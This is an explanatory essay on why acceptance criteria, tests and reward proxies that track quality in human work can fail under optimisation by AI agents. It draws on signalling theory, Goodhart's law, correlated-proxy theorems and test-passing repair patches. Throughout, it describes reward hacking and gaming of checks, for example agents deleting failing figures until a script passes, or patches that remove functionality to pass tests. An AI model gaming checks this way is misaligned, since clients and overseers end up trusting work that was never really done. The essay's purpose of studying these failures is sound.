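# Why acceptance criteria that track quality in human work can fail for work produced by AI agents

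## Why do acceptance criteria track quality when people do the work?

An acceptance criterion is a checkable condition that work must meet before the person who ordered it accepts it. Software teams require a code change to pass its tests, journals require a methods section and a reference list, and a client who bought a market study often checks first that all the promised chapters are there. The finished work handed over is called the deliverable. Judging its quality directly is slow and tends to take the same expertise as producing it, so people measure a proxy, something easier to check that stands in for the quality they want.

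People learn to trust a proxy for quality through experience. An editor may find over the years that manuscripts with careful references are usually sound. The editor's rule comes from a particular body of work, its base population, and until recently people wrote nearly all of that work. AI agents now produce a growing share of deliverables. An agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that carries out a task over many steps, searching, running code and revising files with little supervision. To judge whether a criterion that sorted human work well will also sort agents' work well, one has to know why it worked for human work.

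Suppose a charitable foundation commissions a research report on whether a cheap water filter reduces childhood illness. Its brief requires the report to cite at least 20 sources, contain six named sections, and pass a check by a program that looks up each figure and confirms that the cited source contains it. The foundation wants a correct answer about filters, argued well enough to base spending on. A report could meet all three requirements and still get the answer wrong, but the requirements work tolerably well when people write the report.

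### How developers push agents toward a criterion

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that the reward function may give the right score only in the circumstances its designer thought about. If a developer awards one point for including twenty sources, another for writing six sections and another for passing the script, training makes the model better at earning those points. It makes the model's claims about water filters more accurate only as far as accuracy helps to earn them.

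A developer can also ask the model for several versions of the same report, score them all and keep the best. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of versions. It doesn't require training the model, so a client can do it too with a script.

### Skill and care leave traces

Someone who wants to learn whether the filters work will read many studies, and that reading both helps make the report correct and gives them plenty to cite. Statisticians would call the reading a common cause, because the citations don't themselves make the report correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when a system optimises a proxy, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be longer, but a system that selects for length gets longer answers with no gain in quality. A client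 who only reads the reports that come in can ignore whether citations cause quality or just accompany it, since they predict quality either way. The difference matters once someone can produce the citations without doing the reading.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how workers' effort showed in the short written proposals they used to bid for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They had a language model score about 960,000 proposals from before the release of ChatGPT on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post, for a total between 0 and 18. They used click data to measure the time spent on each proposal. Proposals that took longer scored higher, even among proposals by the same worker. Among hired workers, a higher score predicted that the job would end with a five-star rating. After controlling for time spent, the score's predictive weight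 fell by about 41%, and with a refined measure of effort, the score no longer added any detectable predictive power.

The text was useful mostly as evidence of effort, and the effort was small. The average proposal took just under a minute and a half. Even so, employers treated a proposal one standard deviation better as equivalent to a bid about $26 lower, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250.

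### The sign costs a careless author more

Common causes cannot fully explain why acceptance criteria track quality, because a careless author who reads the brief knows that the foundation will count sources and could simply supply them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why this often does not happen, using the case of employers who can see an applicant's education but not the applicant's productivity. Education can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones only if getting it demands more money, time or effort from the less productive ones.

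Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 each to an employer. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education meets a threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker who gets the education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, as the employer expected, so it sorts the groups perfectly even though it makes nobody more productive in this model. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

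The foundation's careful author already has the 20 sources. A careless author would have to find 20 plausible ones, work out what they contain and fit them in. After that, doing the job properly would take little extra effort.

If a tool cuts the cost of reaching the threshold to 0.1 for both groups, the less productive worker nets 1.9 with the education and 1 without, so everyone gets it. If the two groups are equal in size, an employer who still pays 2 receives work worth 1.5 on average. Raising the threshold does not help as long as the cost stays small and equal, because the sorting came from the difference in cost. For the same reason, asking for 40 sources instead of 20 would do little. Galdin and Silbert's data fit this. Before ChatGPT, employers paid for the five scored items about tailoring, which a worker had to do afresh for each job. Their willingness to pay for the other four,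 including clean grammar and a professional tone, was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a worker can write a grammatical paragraph once and reuse it for every job.

In Spence's model, employers estimate from past hires how productive a person with a given education is likely to be, and they revise the estimate as they see how new hires turn out. Correcting a rule this way depends on learning the outcomes. A foundation that pays for filters based on a wrong report may not learn of the error for years, and could go on trusting 20 citations long after they had stopped being informative.

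### Rules that nobody writes down

The brief for the filter report does not forbid inventing an interview or leaving out the one large trial that found no effect. Such rules are unnecessary because most professional authors would do neither, and those tempted would worry about their reputation.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the general point with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for moving them. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person paid per box would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it. Courts and customs fill the gaps in human contracts with implied terms, and a worker who breaks the vase could be charged for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

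Acceptance criteria can be short because they only have to screen for what differs between the people likely to do the work. Professional authors vary rather little in honesty about sources but a lot in thoroughness and time spent, so a client can get by with checks on thoroughness. Writing a longer list helps only to a limited extent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that contracts stay incomplete however hard the drafters try, because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting costs money, and some of what matters can't be verified at a reasonable price. "The answer about filters is correct" is an example of a term that can't be verified at a reasonable price.

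The box-carrying robot probably overstates the gap between current agents and human workers. The robot had learned only about boxes, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about vases, fraud and professional duty. It is an empirical question how far that knowledge governs an agent's behavior when its reward depends only on the specified task. The outside sanctions are still mostly missing, since an agent has no wages to lose.

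### What a pass is worth

When people say that a criterion works, they may mean that scores correlate with quality across many deliverables, or that a deliverable which passes is likely to be good. Galdin and Silbert estimate the correlation at 0.55 for Freelancer.com proposals before ChatGPT, which means the score accounts for about 30% of the variation in ability. This estimate is less direct than their regressions because it comes from a model that assumes Spence-style signalling. But the foundation is judging a single report, so it needs to know the chance that a report which passes is good.

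That chance depends on the share of all reports that are good (s), the share of good reports that pass (g) and the share of poor reports that pass (p):

chance that a passing report is good = s·g / (s·g + (1 − s)·p)

All three inputs can change with the author. The figures below are invented, and each row describes 100 reports.

| Who wrote the reports | Good reports | Good ones that pass | Poor ones that pass | Chance that a passing report is good | Correlation of passing with quality |
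|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established human authors | 60 | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 93% | 0.79 |
| Weaker human authors | 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 69% | 0.73 |
| An agent with twenty tries per report | 60 | 60 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 63% | 0.28 |
| A very capable agent that meets the criteria regardless | 90 | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |

With the weaker human authors, the criterion still passes 90% of good reports and 10% of poor ones. The correlation barely changes, but nearly a third of the reports that pass are now poor, because more of these authors' reports are poor.

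The agent with twenty tries is as good at research as the established authors, and each single try at a poor report has the same 10% chance of passing. It just keeps trying. The chance that at least one version in twenty passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, which is where the 35 of 40 comes from. (This treats the tries as independent. Versions from one model resemble each other, so the real figure would usually be lower.)

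Passing is unrelated to quality in the very capable agent's work, but nine in ten of its passing reports are still good, because nine in ten of all its reports are. The foundation could drop the check and do equally well. In studies of agent output, then, a correlation of zero doesn't mean the accepted work is bad. Most of it may be good without the criterion having contributed anything.

### When people aim at the sign

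Even when people do the work, a criterion can stop tracking quality once they aim to meet the criterion itself. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the chosen measures. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It became known as Goodhart's law, and theorists have since divided it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes.

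The psychologist Donald Campbell argued similarly about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to the final test. Soviet nail factories made large nails when their target was total weight and small ones when it was the number of nails. Campbell says that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. He also says that school tests may well indicate achievement under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lose that value when scores become the goal of the teaching. Pupils taught in the ordinary way are the base population on which the test came to be trusted, and the Texarkana pupils no longer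 belonged to it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeat economists' standard advice for jobs in which one part is easy to measure and another is not. It can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable part, for instance by paying teachers a fixed salary, so that workers don't shift effort away from the rest.

### What changes when an agent does the work

The most visible change is in the effort needed to produce a sign of quality, though the evidence comes from people who write with AI help, not from agents working alone. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that drafts proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.88 on Galdin and Silbert's scale, against 5.16 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, hiring had jumped at scores of about 12 and above. More than half of the tool's proposals scored in that range, so they would have passed an employer's cut-off of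 12. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took more time tended to score lower.

Across the whole market, scores stopped predicting five-star completion. The later sample is much smaller (1,659 hires against 8,185), but that doesn't explain the drop, because even the top of the later estimate's margin of error is only about half the earlier figure. The proposals hadn't all become alike either, since their scores varied more than before.

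A sign of quality can still be informative after it becomes easier to produce. In the experiments reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators tried to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT raised the evaluators' errors by only 4% to 9% on average. Evaluators became more accurate at judging writers from non-English-speaking countries, because the experts in that group gained more from the tool than the non-experts. This agrees with Spence's condition, since the effect depends on whether the tool narrows or widens the gap between good and bad producers.

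AI assistance mostly seems to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger writers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found the largest improvements among workers who had previously written worst. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise finds that language models help lower-quality applicants most. These applicants got no extra interviews as a result, however, because the improvement was in standardised passages of the cover letter that have little influence on recruiters.

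When one agent writes everything, the difference in effort needed to meet the criteria may disappear, because Spence's mechanism depends on differences between the people it sorts. Writing six section headings takes an agent the same trivial effort whether the report is sound or worthless. The fact-checking script is harder to satisfy, since the figures have to appear in real sources, but an agent can still pass it with figures that are easy to find and irrelevant.

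AI agents also widen the range of possible deliverables. A person who has not done the research can rarely produce a complete, fluent report with 20 real citations and no failed checks, so polished but empty reports are rare in human work, and clients have had little practice spotting them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a similar early case, in which OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system scored highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race. Points are presumably a fair guide to racing skill among people who are trying to win.

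The number of attempts also matters. A human author submits a report once, perhaps twice after comments, so the share of poor reports that pass the script stays near the 10% in the invented table. An agent can produce twenty versions in an afternoon, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. If it can run the script itself, it does not need luck, because the output lists the figures that failed. The agent can delete or replace those figures and rerun the script until nothing fails, and the conclusion about water filters may be no closer to the truth than in the first draft.

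## What does optimisation do to a correlation?

Optimising for a long source list, by selection or training, changes the mix of reports the foundation receives. The foundation learned that sources go with quality from the old mix, so the effect on quality depends on what the new mix contains.

### Four ways for the link to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains the four forms of Goodhart's law in detail. It expands Garrabrant's earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

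Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. The length of a source list depends partly on the report's quality and partly on other things, such as the author's taste for long lists. If the foundation picks the report with the most sources, it selects partly for quality and partly for that taste. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

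In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches reports unlike the ones from which the foundation learned its rule. The rule may have been too simple. Perhaps quality climbs steeply between 5 and 20 sources and then levels off, so an editor who has only seen that range expects too much of a report with 40. Reports in the new range may instead come from a different process. An author with two weeks can read 20 studies properly, but would have to skim to list 60. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can tolerate. Selecting reports far enough outside the familiar range is enough to cause the failure, even if nobody tampers with anything.

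Causal Goodhart arises when the person in charge intervenes instead of selecting. If the foundation's staff append a standard bibliography of 20 filter studies to every report, every report meets the criterion and the count carries no information. Intervening on a common cause, such as reading time, can also weaken the correlation between source count and quality. If the foundation pays every author for the same 60 hours of reading, the reports probably improve, but reading time no longer differs between authors, so the remaining differences in source counts mostly reflect citing habits.

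Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. A filter manufacturer who knows that the foundation shortlists reports by source count could sponsor well-sourced reports that favour its product, filling the shortlist with its own opinions. Manheim and Garrabrant associate this case with Campbell's law. They distinguish it from the "cobra effect", in which the reward itself gives the other party a reason to distort the measure. The name comes from a possibly legendary episode in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. A developer who rewards an agent for its source count similarly gives the agent a reason to inflate that count.

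These forms overlap. A padded source list is adversarial because of who made it and why, and extremal because of how it compares with earlier reports. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together and that adversarial cases work through the other three. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The mathematics gives some support to the second objection, since regressional Goodhart on its own need not make optimisation harmful.

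### Quality still rises when the only problem is noise

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regressional case as

M = G + noise

where G is the quality of a report, M is its score, and the noise follows a normal distribution. Suppose that quality is also normal and independent of the noise. Then the expected quality of a report with score m is

average quality + k × (m − average score), where k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

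Since k lies between 0 and 1, expected quality rises with the score, but by less than the score does. Suppose quality has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 on an open-ended scale, and the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then k is 0.64, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.8. The best-scoring of 20 reports has an average score of about 10.7 and an average quality of about 9.0. With 100 reports, these averages rise to about 12.3 and 10.0. The winning score overstates quality on average, but choosing the best-scoring report still gives much higher quality than choosing at random, which would average 6.

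Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* that the correlation does collapse in a sense. If the foundation only looks at reports above some cut-off score, the correlation between score and quality within that group falls towards zero as the cut-off rises. But the group's average quality keeps rising, as long as quality varies more than the error does. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

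Their result allows the error to depend on quality, but requires the two to be jointly normal. The relationship between score and quality is then linear even at extreme scores, so a positive correlation in the base population means that quality keeps rising with the score and extremal Goodhart cannot happen.

### A correlation of 0.97 that optimisation reverses

Now suppose that human reports on water filters come in three kinds (the numbers are invented).

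| Kind of report | Share of all reports | Sources | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 49.95% | 20 | 8 |
| Thin | 49.95% | 5 | 4 |
| Skimmed | 0.1% | 60 | 2 |

The correlation between sources and quality is about 0.97, far above the 0.8 in the noise example, and mean quality is about 6. The foundation would probably not know that skimmed reports exist. If it had reviewed 200 past reports, there would be an 82% chance that none was skimmed, and in that case the correlation in its records would be exactly 1.

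If the foundation selects mildly, accepting any report with at least 20 sources, average quality rises to about 8. If it accepts only reports with the largest number of sources anyone supplies, quality falls to 2. Selection of intermediate strength gives results in between. Suppose the foundation orders n reports from this population and keeps the one with the most sources.

| Reports ordered | Chance that the kept report is skimmed | Average quality of the kept report |
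|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 7.0 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.4 |
| 407 | 33% | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2.0 |

Quality peaks at nine reports. From 407 onwards, the foundation would do better to pick a report at random.

A correlation weights each kind of report by how common it is, but the result of full maximisation depends only on which report scores highest, however rare it is. One report in a thousand can therefore have little effect on the correlation and still decide the outcome.

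*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind and calls it Goldilocks' Law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect reward does worse than one acting without any information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, at least one imperfect reward will always lead it to improve on the status quo.

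Choosing among n drafts can make any given kind of report at most n times as common as it was. With 20 drafts, the share of skimmed reports rises from 0.1% to just under 2%. Training has no such limit, and the bottom row of the table applies as soon as an agent learns to produce a 60-source list on demand.

### How much protection a correlation gives

The example suggests that a correlation is reliable only while the new reports resemble the old ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this idea in a definition and a theorem. The paper is about reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a system's rule for choosing actions and the "true reward" is what its designer really wants. Its definitions start from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving.

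A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes measures that were never reasonable proxies, such as the exact opposite of what the designer wants. The comparison with the base policy sets how bad an outcome must be to count as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a designer whose optimised system does worse than ordinary behaviour might as well have used ordinary behaviour. In the table above, the drop from 7.9 to 7.4 is therefore not reward hacking, but any result below the original average of about 6 is.

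Their theorem sets a floor under the change in true reward. It measures both gains in standard deviations of the base population:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The term χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new mix of work is from the base population. Each kind of work has a ratio, its new share divided by its old share, and χ² is the average of this ratio over the new mix, minus 1. It is zero when the mix hasn't changed and becomes large when a kind of work that was rare becomes common.

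To prove this, let p be a report's proxy score and q its quality, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 in the base population. Let w be the ratio of the report's new share to its old share, and let d = p − rq.

1. In the base population d has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. In the new mix, the average of d is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain.
3. That average also equals the base-population average of (w − 1)d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, it is at most √(average of (w − 1)² × average of d²).
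4. The first average under the root is χ² and the second is 1 − r². So proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

For the filter reports, r is 0.966. If the foundation accepts only the 20-source reports, the proxy gain is 0.97 standard deviations and χ² is about 1. The theorem then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.74, and the actual gain is 1.00. If the foundation accepts only the 60-source reports, the proxy gain is 6.21, but χ² is 999, because these reports go from a thousandth of the total to all of it. The theorem's lower bound on the true gain becomes (6.21 − 8.15) / 0.966, or about −2.01, which almost exactly matches the actual change of about −2.00. With the same proxy gain and χ², only a correlation above 0.98 would rule out a loss.

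Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper floor:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

For the 60-source reports, this matches the actual change exactly.

The guarantee fails entirely when optimisation produces something that never occurred in the base population, because χ² is then infinite. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward could then be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. This matters for agents because they can produce kinds of report that no human author would have written.

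The theorem can also be too pessimistic. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any r between 0 and 1, there are cases where a policy could improve both the proxy and the true reward, yet the floor never rises above zero.

### Four simulated cases

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in four realistic settings and a small toy environment. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward well below the base policy's level.

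In the traffic simulation, a few computer-controlled cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The designer wants short journey times and uses average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, journeys tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. The trained car learned to stop permanently on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, which kept average speed high, but journey times for the cars stuck behind the stopped car grew without limit. Human drivers almost never do this, so the behaviour hardly affected the original correlation.

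In the pandemic simulation, a system sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political damage from its decisions. In the glucose simulation, a system gives insulin to diabetic patients. The true reward reflects the patient's health risk, but the proxy gives more weight to the cost of the insulin. The fourth setting trains a chatbot on the ratings of a small reward model (a model that learns from human preferences to score answers), while a much larger reward model stands in for true quality.

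The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with a penalty on χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The last column comes from training that rewards the proxy but, as the theorem suggests, subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With this penalty, all four systems improved on the base policy while still optimising the flawed proxy. This suggests that much of the harm came from moving too far from the base policy. However, the gain was small in the pandemic setting, where a system trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65.

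These results show that a good correlation can fail badly, but they don't show how often it does. The three non-chatbot simulations came from an earlier collection of reward-hacking examples, and Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that hacking would occur when there was no penalty. The last column also somewhat overstates what a developer could expect from a penalty, because it uses the type and strength that gave the best true reward. Liu and colleagues note that a developer who cannot observe the true reward cannot choose this way. The chatbot's "true" quality is only a rating from another, larger model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot directly on the larger model's ratings, because they found that with enough optimisation these could be hacked too.

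### When errors are independent, the tails decide

The χ² theorem covers the worst case for a given correlation. With more information about the errors in a score, one can sometimes show that even unlimited optimisation is safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as quality plus error, as in the regressional model, but allows distributions other than the normal. Whether unlimited optimisation is safe then depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The paper calls an error heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed.

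Suppose a report's score is the sum of its quality and some random error, and it scores 8 points above average. It could have 4 points of extra quality and 4 points of error in its favour, or no extra quality and 8 points of error. If quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the even split is about nine million times as likely (e¹⁶), because a value of 8 is so improbable. The top-scoring reports will therefore tend to have a good deal of both. If the probability of each quantity instead falls off like e^(−√x), which is a heavy tail, then 8 and 0 is about three times as likely as 4 and 4. High scores then tend to come from one extreme value, and if error has the heavier tail, that value is nearly always error.

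Kwa and colleagues prove both cases for errors that are independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough, the average quality of reports scoring above a cut-off grows without limit as the cut-off rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality falls back to what it was without selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected reports end up no worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that the error's tail determines the outcome in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

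*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations of picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates. When the errors in the score were normally distributed, quality rose throughout. When the errors had moderately to very heavy tails, quality peaked and then declined at all six correlations tested. A higher correlation made the decline later and smaller but didn't remove it. When the tails were only slightly heavier than normal, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, though the theory predicts a decline with more. A client who sees quality improve up to 500 drafts therefore can't conclude that it would keep improving.

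Heavy tails also cause a problem in training. Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting from the original model, and they usually measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while keeping this divergence arbitrarily small.

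If an output scoring at least 1,000 turns up once in a billion attempts, and a model learns to produce such an output 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 10 or more, even if the other 99% of its outputs are no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 that results from picking the better of two drafts. It stays small because it uses the logarithm of the change in the rare output's probability. The χ² divergence uses the ratio itself and comes to about 100,000, which is one reason Laidlaw and colleagues prefer it as a penalty.

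Best-of-n selection is less exposed because it would need an enormous number of drafts to make a one-in-a-billion output common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the best of n scores grows no faster than a power of log n, and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

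Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open-source reward models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were close to a normal distribution. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores, on strings so improbable that a model could gain very little by producing them. This evidence suggests that the reward models' scores have light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

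Many acceptance criteria are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a report has its six sections. The error on such a check is bounded, so it has no long tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If optimising a yes-or-no criterion lowers quality, the cause must be that poor work passes more often than good work, which means the error depends on quality.

### Manipulation is not independent noise

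The reassuring theorems for light tails assume that the error is independent of quality. That is plausible when the error comes from a reviewer giving lower marks when tired, but much less plausible when a report is designed to win the reviewer over. Reviewers of ordinary reports can usually tell a sound argument from a weak one, so their approval is evidence of quality. A sufficiently skilled manipulator could write a report that exploits the reviewer's blind spots, and the correlation between approval and quality might then disappear or reverse. The error in that case comes from how the author wrote the report rather than from random noise, and it may well be largest where the argument is weakest.

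Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. Their negative result still has some force, because it shows that hard selection can be useless even when nobody manipulates anything. The positive result is more vulnerable, because a small amount of dependence can make it fail. In their example, a light-tailed error affects only reports of middling quality. Scores are then perfectly accurate for excellent reports, yet hard selection returns middling ones, because error can raise only their scores.

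*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that if a reviewer's errors are independent of quality, selecting reports by score can never lower their average quality. Among reports with the same error, a cut-off on the score removes only those with the lowest quality. If the errors depend on quality, selection can lower average quality, even when the reviewer is right on average about every kind of report. Suppose that half the reports have quality 7 and always score 7. The other half have quality 5 but are hard to judge, and the reviewer gives half of them 8 and half of them 2. Their average score is 5, which matches their quality. A foundation that accepts only reports scoring 8 gets quality 5 every time, while choosing at random would give it 6 on average.

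*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out when this kind of reversal sets in. Suppose that scores are normal for both right and wrong answers, that right answers score higher on average, and that the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

n = exp(gap in averages² / (2 × gap in standard deviations²))

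If the standard deviations differ by half a point and the averages by one point, that happens at about 7 attempts. If the averages differ by two points instead, it happens at about 3,000. So two judge models that both seem to favour correct reports could differ greatly in how many drafts you can safely choose from.

Errors with lighter tails are not always safer. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which low quality goes with large errors in the score, and optimising that score drives quality to its minimum. Among the heavy-tailed errors they consider, those with lighter tails make quality fall faster.

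Dependence probably also explains a conflict in the evidence. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, which should make optimisation safe if errors are independent, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had measured quality declining under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that text that scores higher than it deserves tends to be bad, though they accept that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails. The results of Laidlaw and colleagues also fit dependence better, because all four systems ended up below the base policy, which can't happen through selection with independent errors.

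Limited effort is one simple source of dependence. An author with two weeks who skims 60 abstracts to lengthen the source list has less time to read the large trial that would have changed the conclusion.

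## Does passing the tests still show that code is good?

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite is a collection of such tests, and it almost never covers every input. An engineer could try all 65,536 possible inputs to a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. But a database accepts more combinations of commands than anyone could list, so its developers test cases that seem typical or risky.

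A few tests can be good evidence that code works when its author is trying to solve the problem. Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong weekday for 29 February 2028. A developer would normally find and correct the program's leap-year rule. One test on that date is then good evidence about other leap years, because a correct rule gives the right weekday in all of them. A line of code that returned the right weekday for only that date would also pass, but hardly any developer would write one, so nobody needed a test that could catch it.

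### Repair programs that deleted the problem

Researchers used test suites to judge code changes made by software well before language models could program. GenProg, an automatic repair system, takes a faulty program, deletes lines or copies in lines from elsewhere in the same program, and searches for a version that passes every test. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches (changes to the code) that GenProg and two similar systems had produced.

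| System | Patches examined | Really pass every test | Correct | Passing patches that only remove functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of GenProg's patches had passed because the checks were faulty. Many test scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error, not its output. The tests for the PHP programming language used the patched version of PHP to run the checking script, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

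Of the 110 patches that passed, fewer than 5% were correct. Nearly all the others deleted some code or made a function stop early. These patches passed when the failing test was the only one that used the faulty feature, because nothing failed once the feature was gone. One bug was a badly written safety check in the image library libtiff. The patches for it removed the check, which reopened a security hole that lets an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

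Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It passed the tests on 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and found correct patches for 3, compared with GenProg's 2. Passing the tests was evidently very weak evidence that a bug had been repaired, since a tool that could only remove code did at least as well as one that could also add it.

The human patches for the same bugs were typically correct and usually added or changed logic. Qi and colleagues conclude that a test suite with limited coverage may be adequate for human developers, who understand the application and want a correct patch, but not for an automatic system. The comparison is uneven, though, because GenProg's search space rarely contained a correct patch. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the bugs, and GenProg's contained only 3 of those patches.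 When almost none of the possible patches are correct, even a fairly strict suite will pass mostly bad ones.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to produce correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran the system again. It produced 13 new patches, and all were wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. This is still an improvement for a client, because getting no patch is better than getting one that silently removes a feature.

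The same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured the problem with a second set of tests. The researchers took 998 faulty versions of small programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The repair tools worked with one, and the researchers checked the patches with the other. The median patch from GenProg passed every test in the first suite and 75% of the second. RSRepair, which they tested under an earlier name, had the same median. Giving the tools more complete suites led to better patches. On programs that already passed most of their tests, both tools tended to break more than they fixed.

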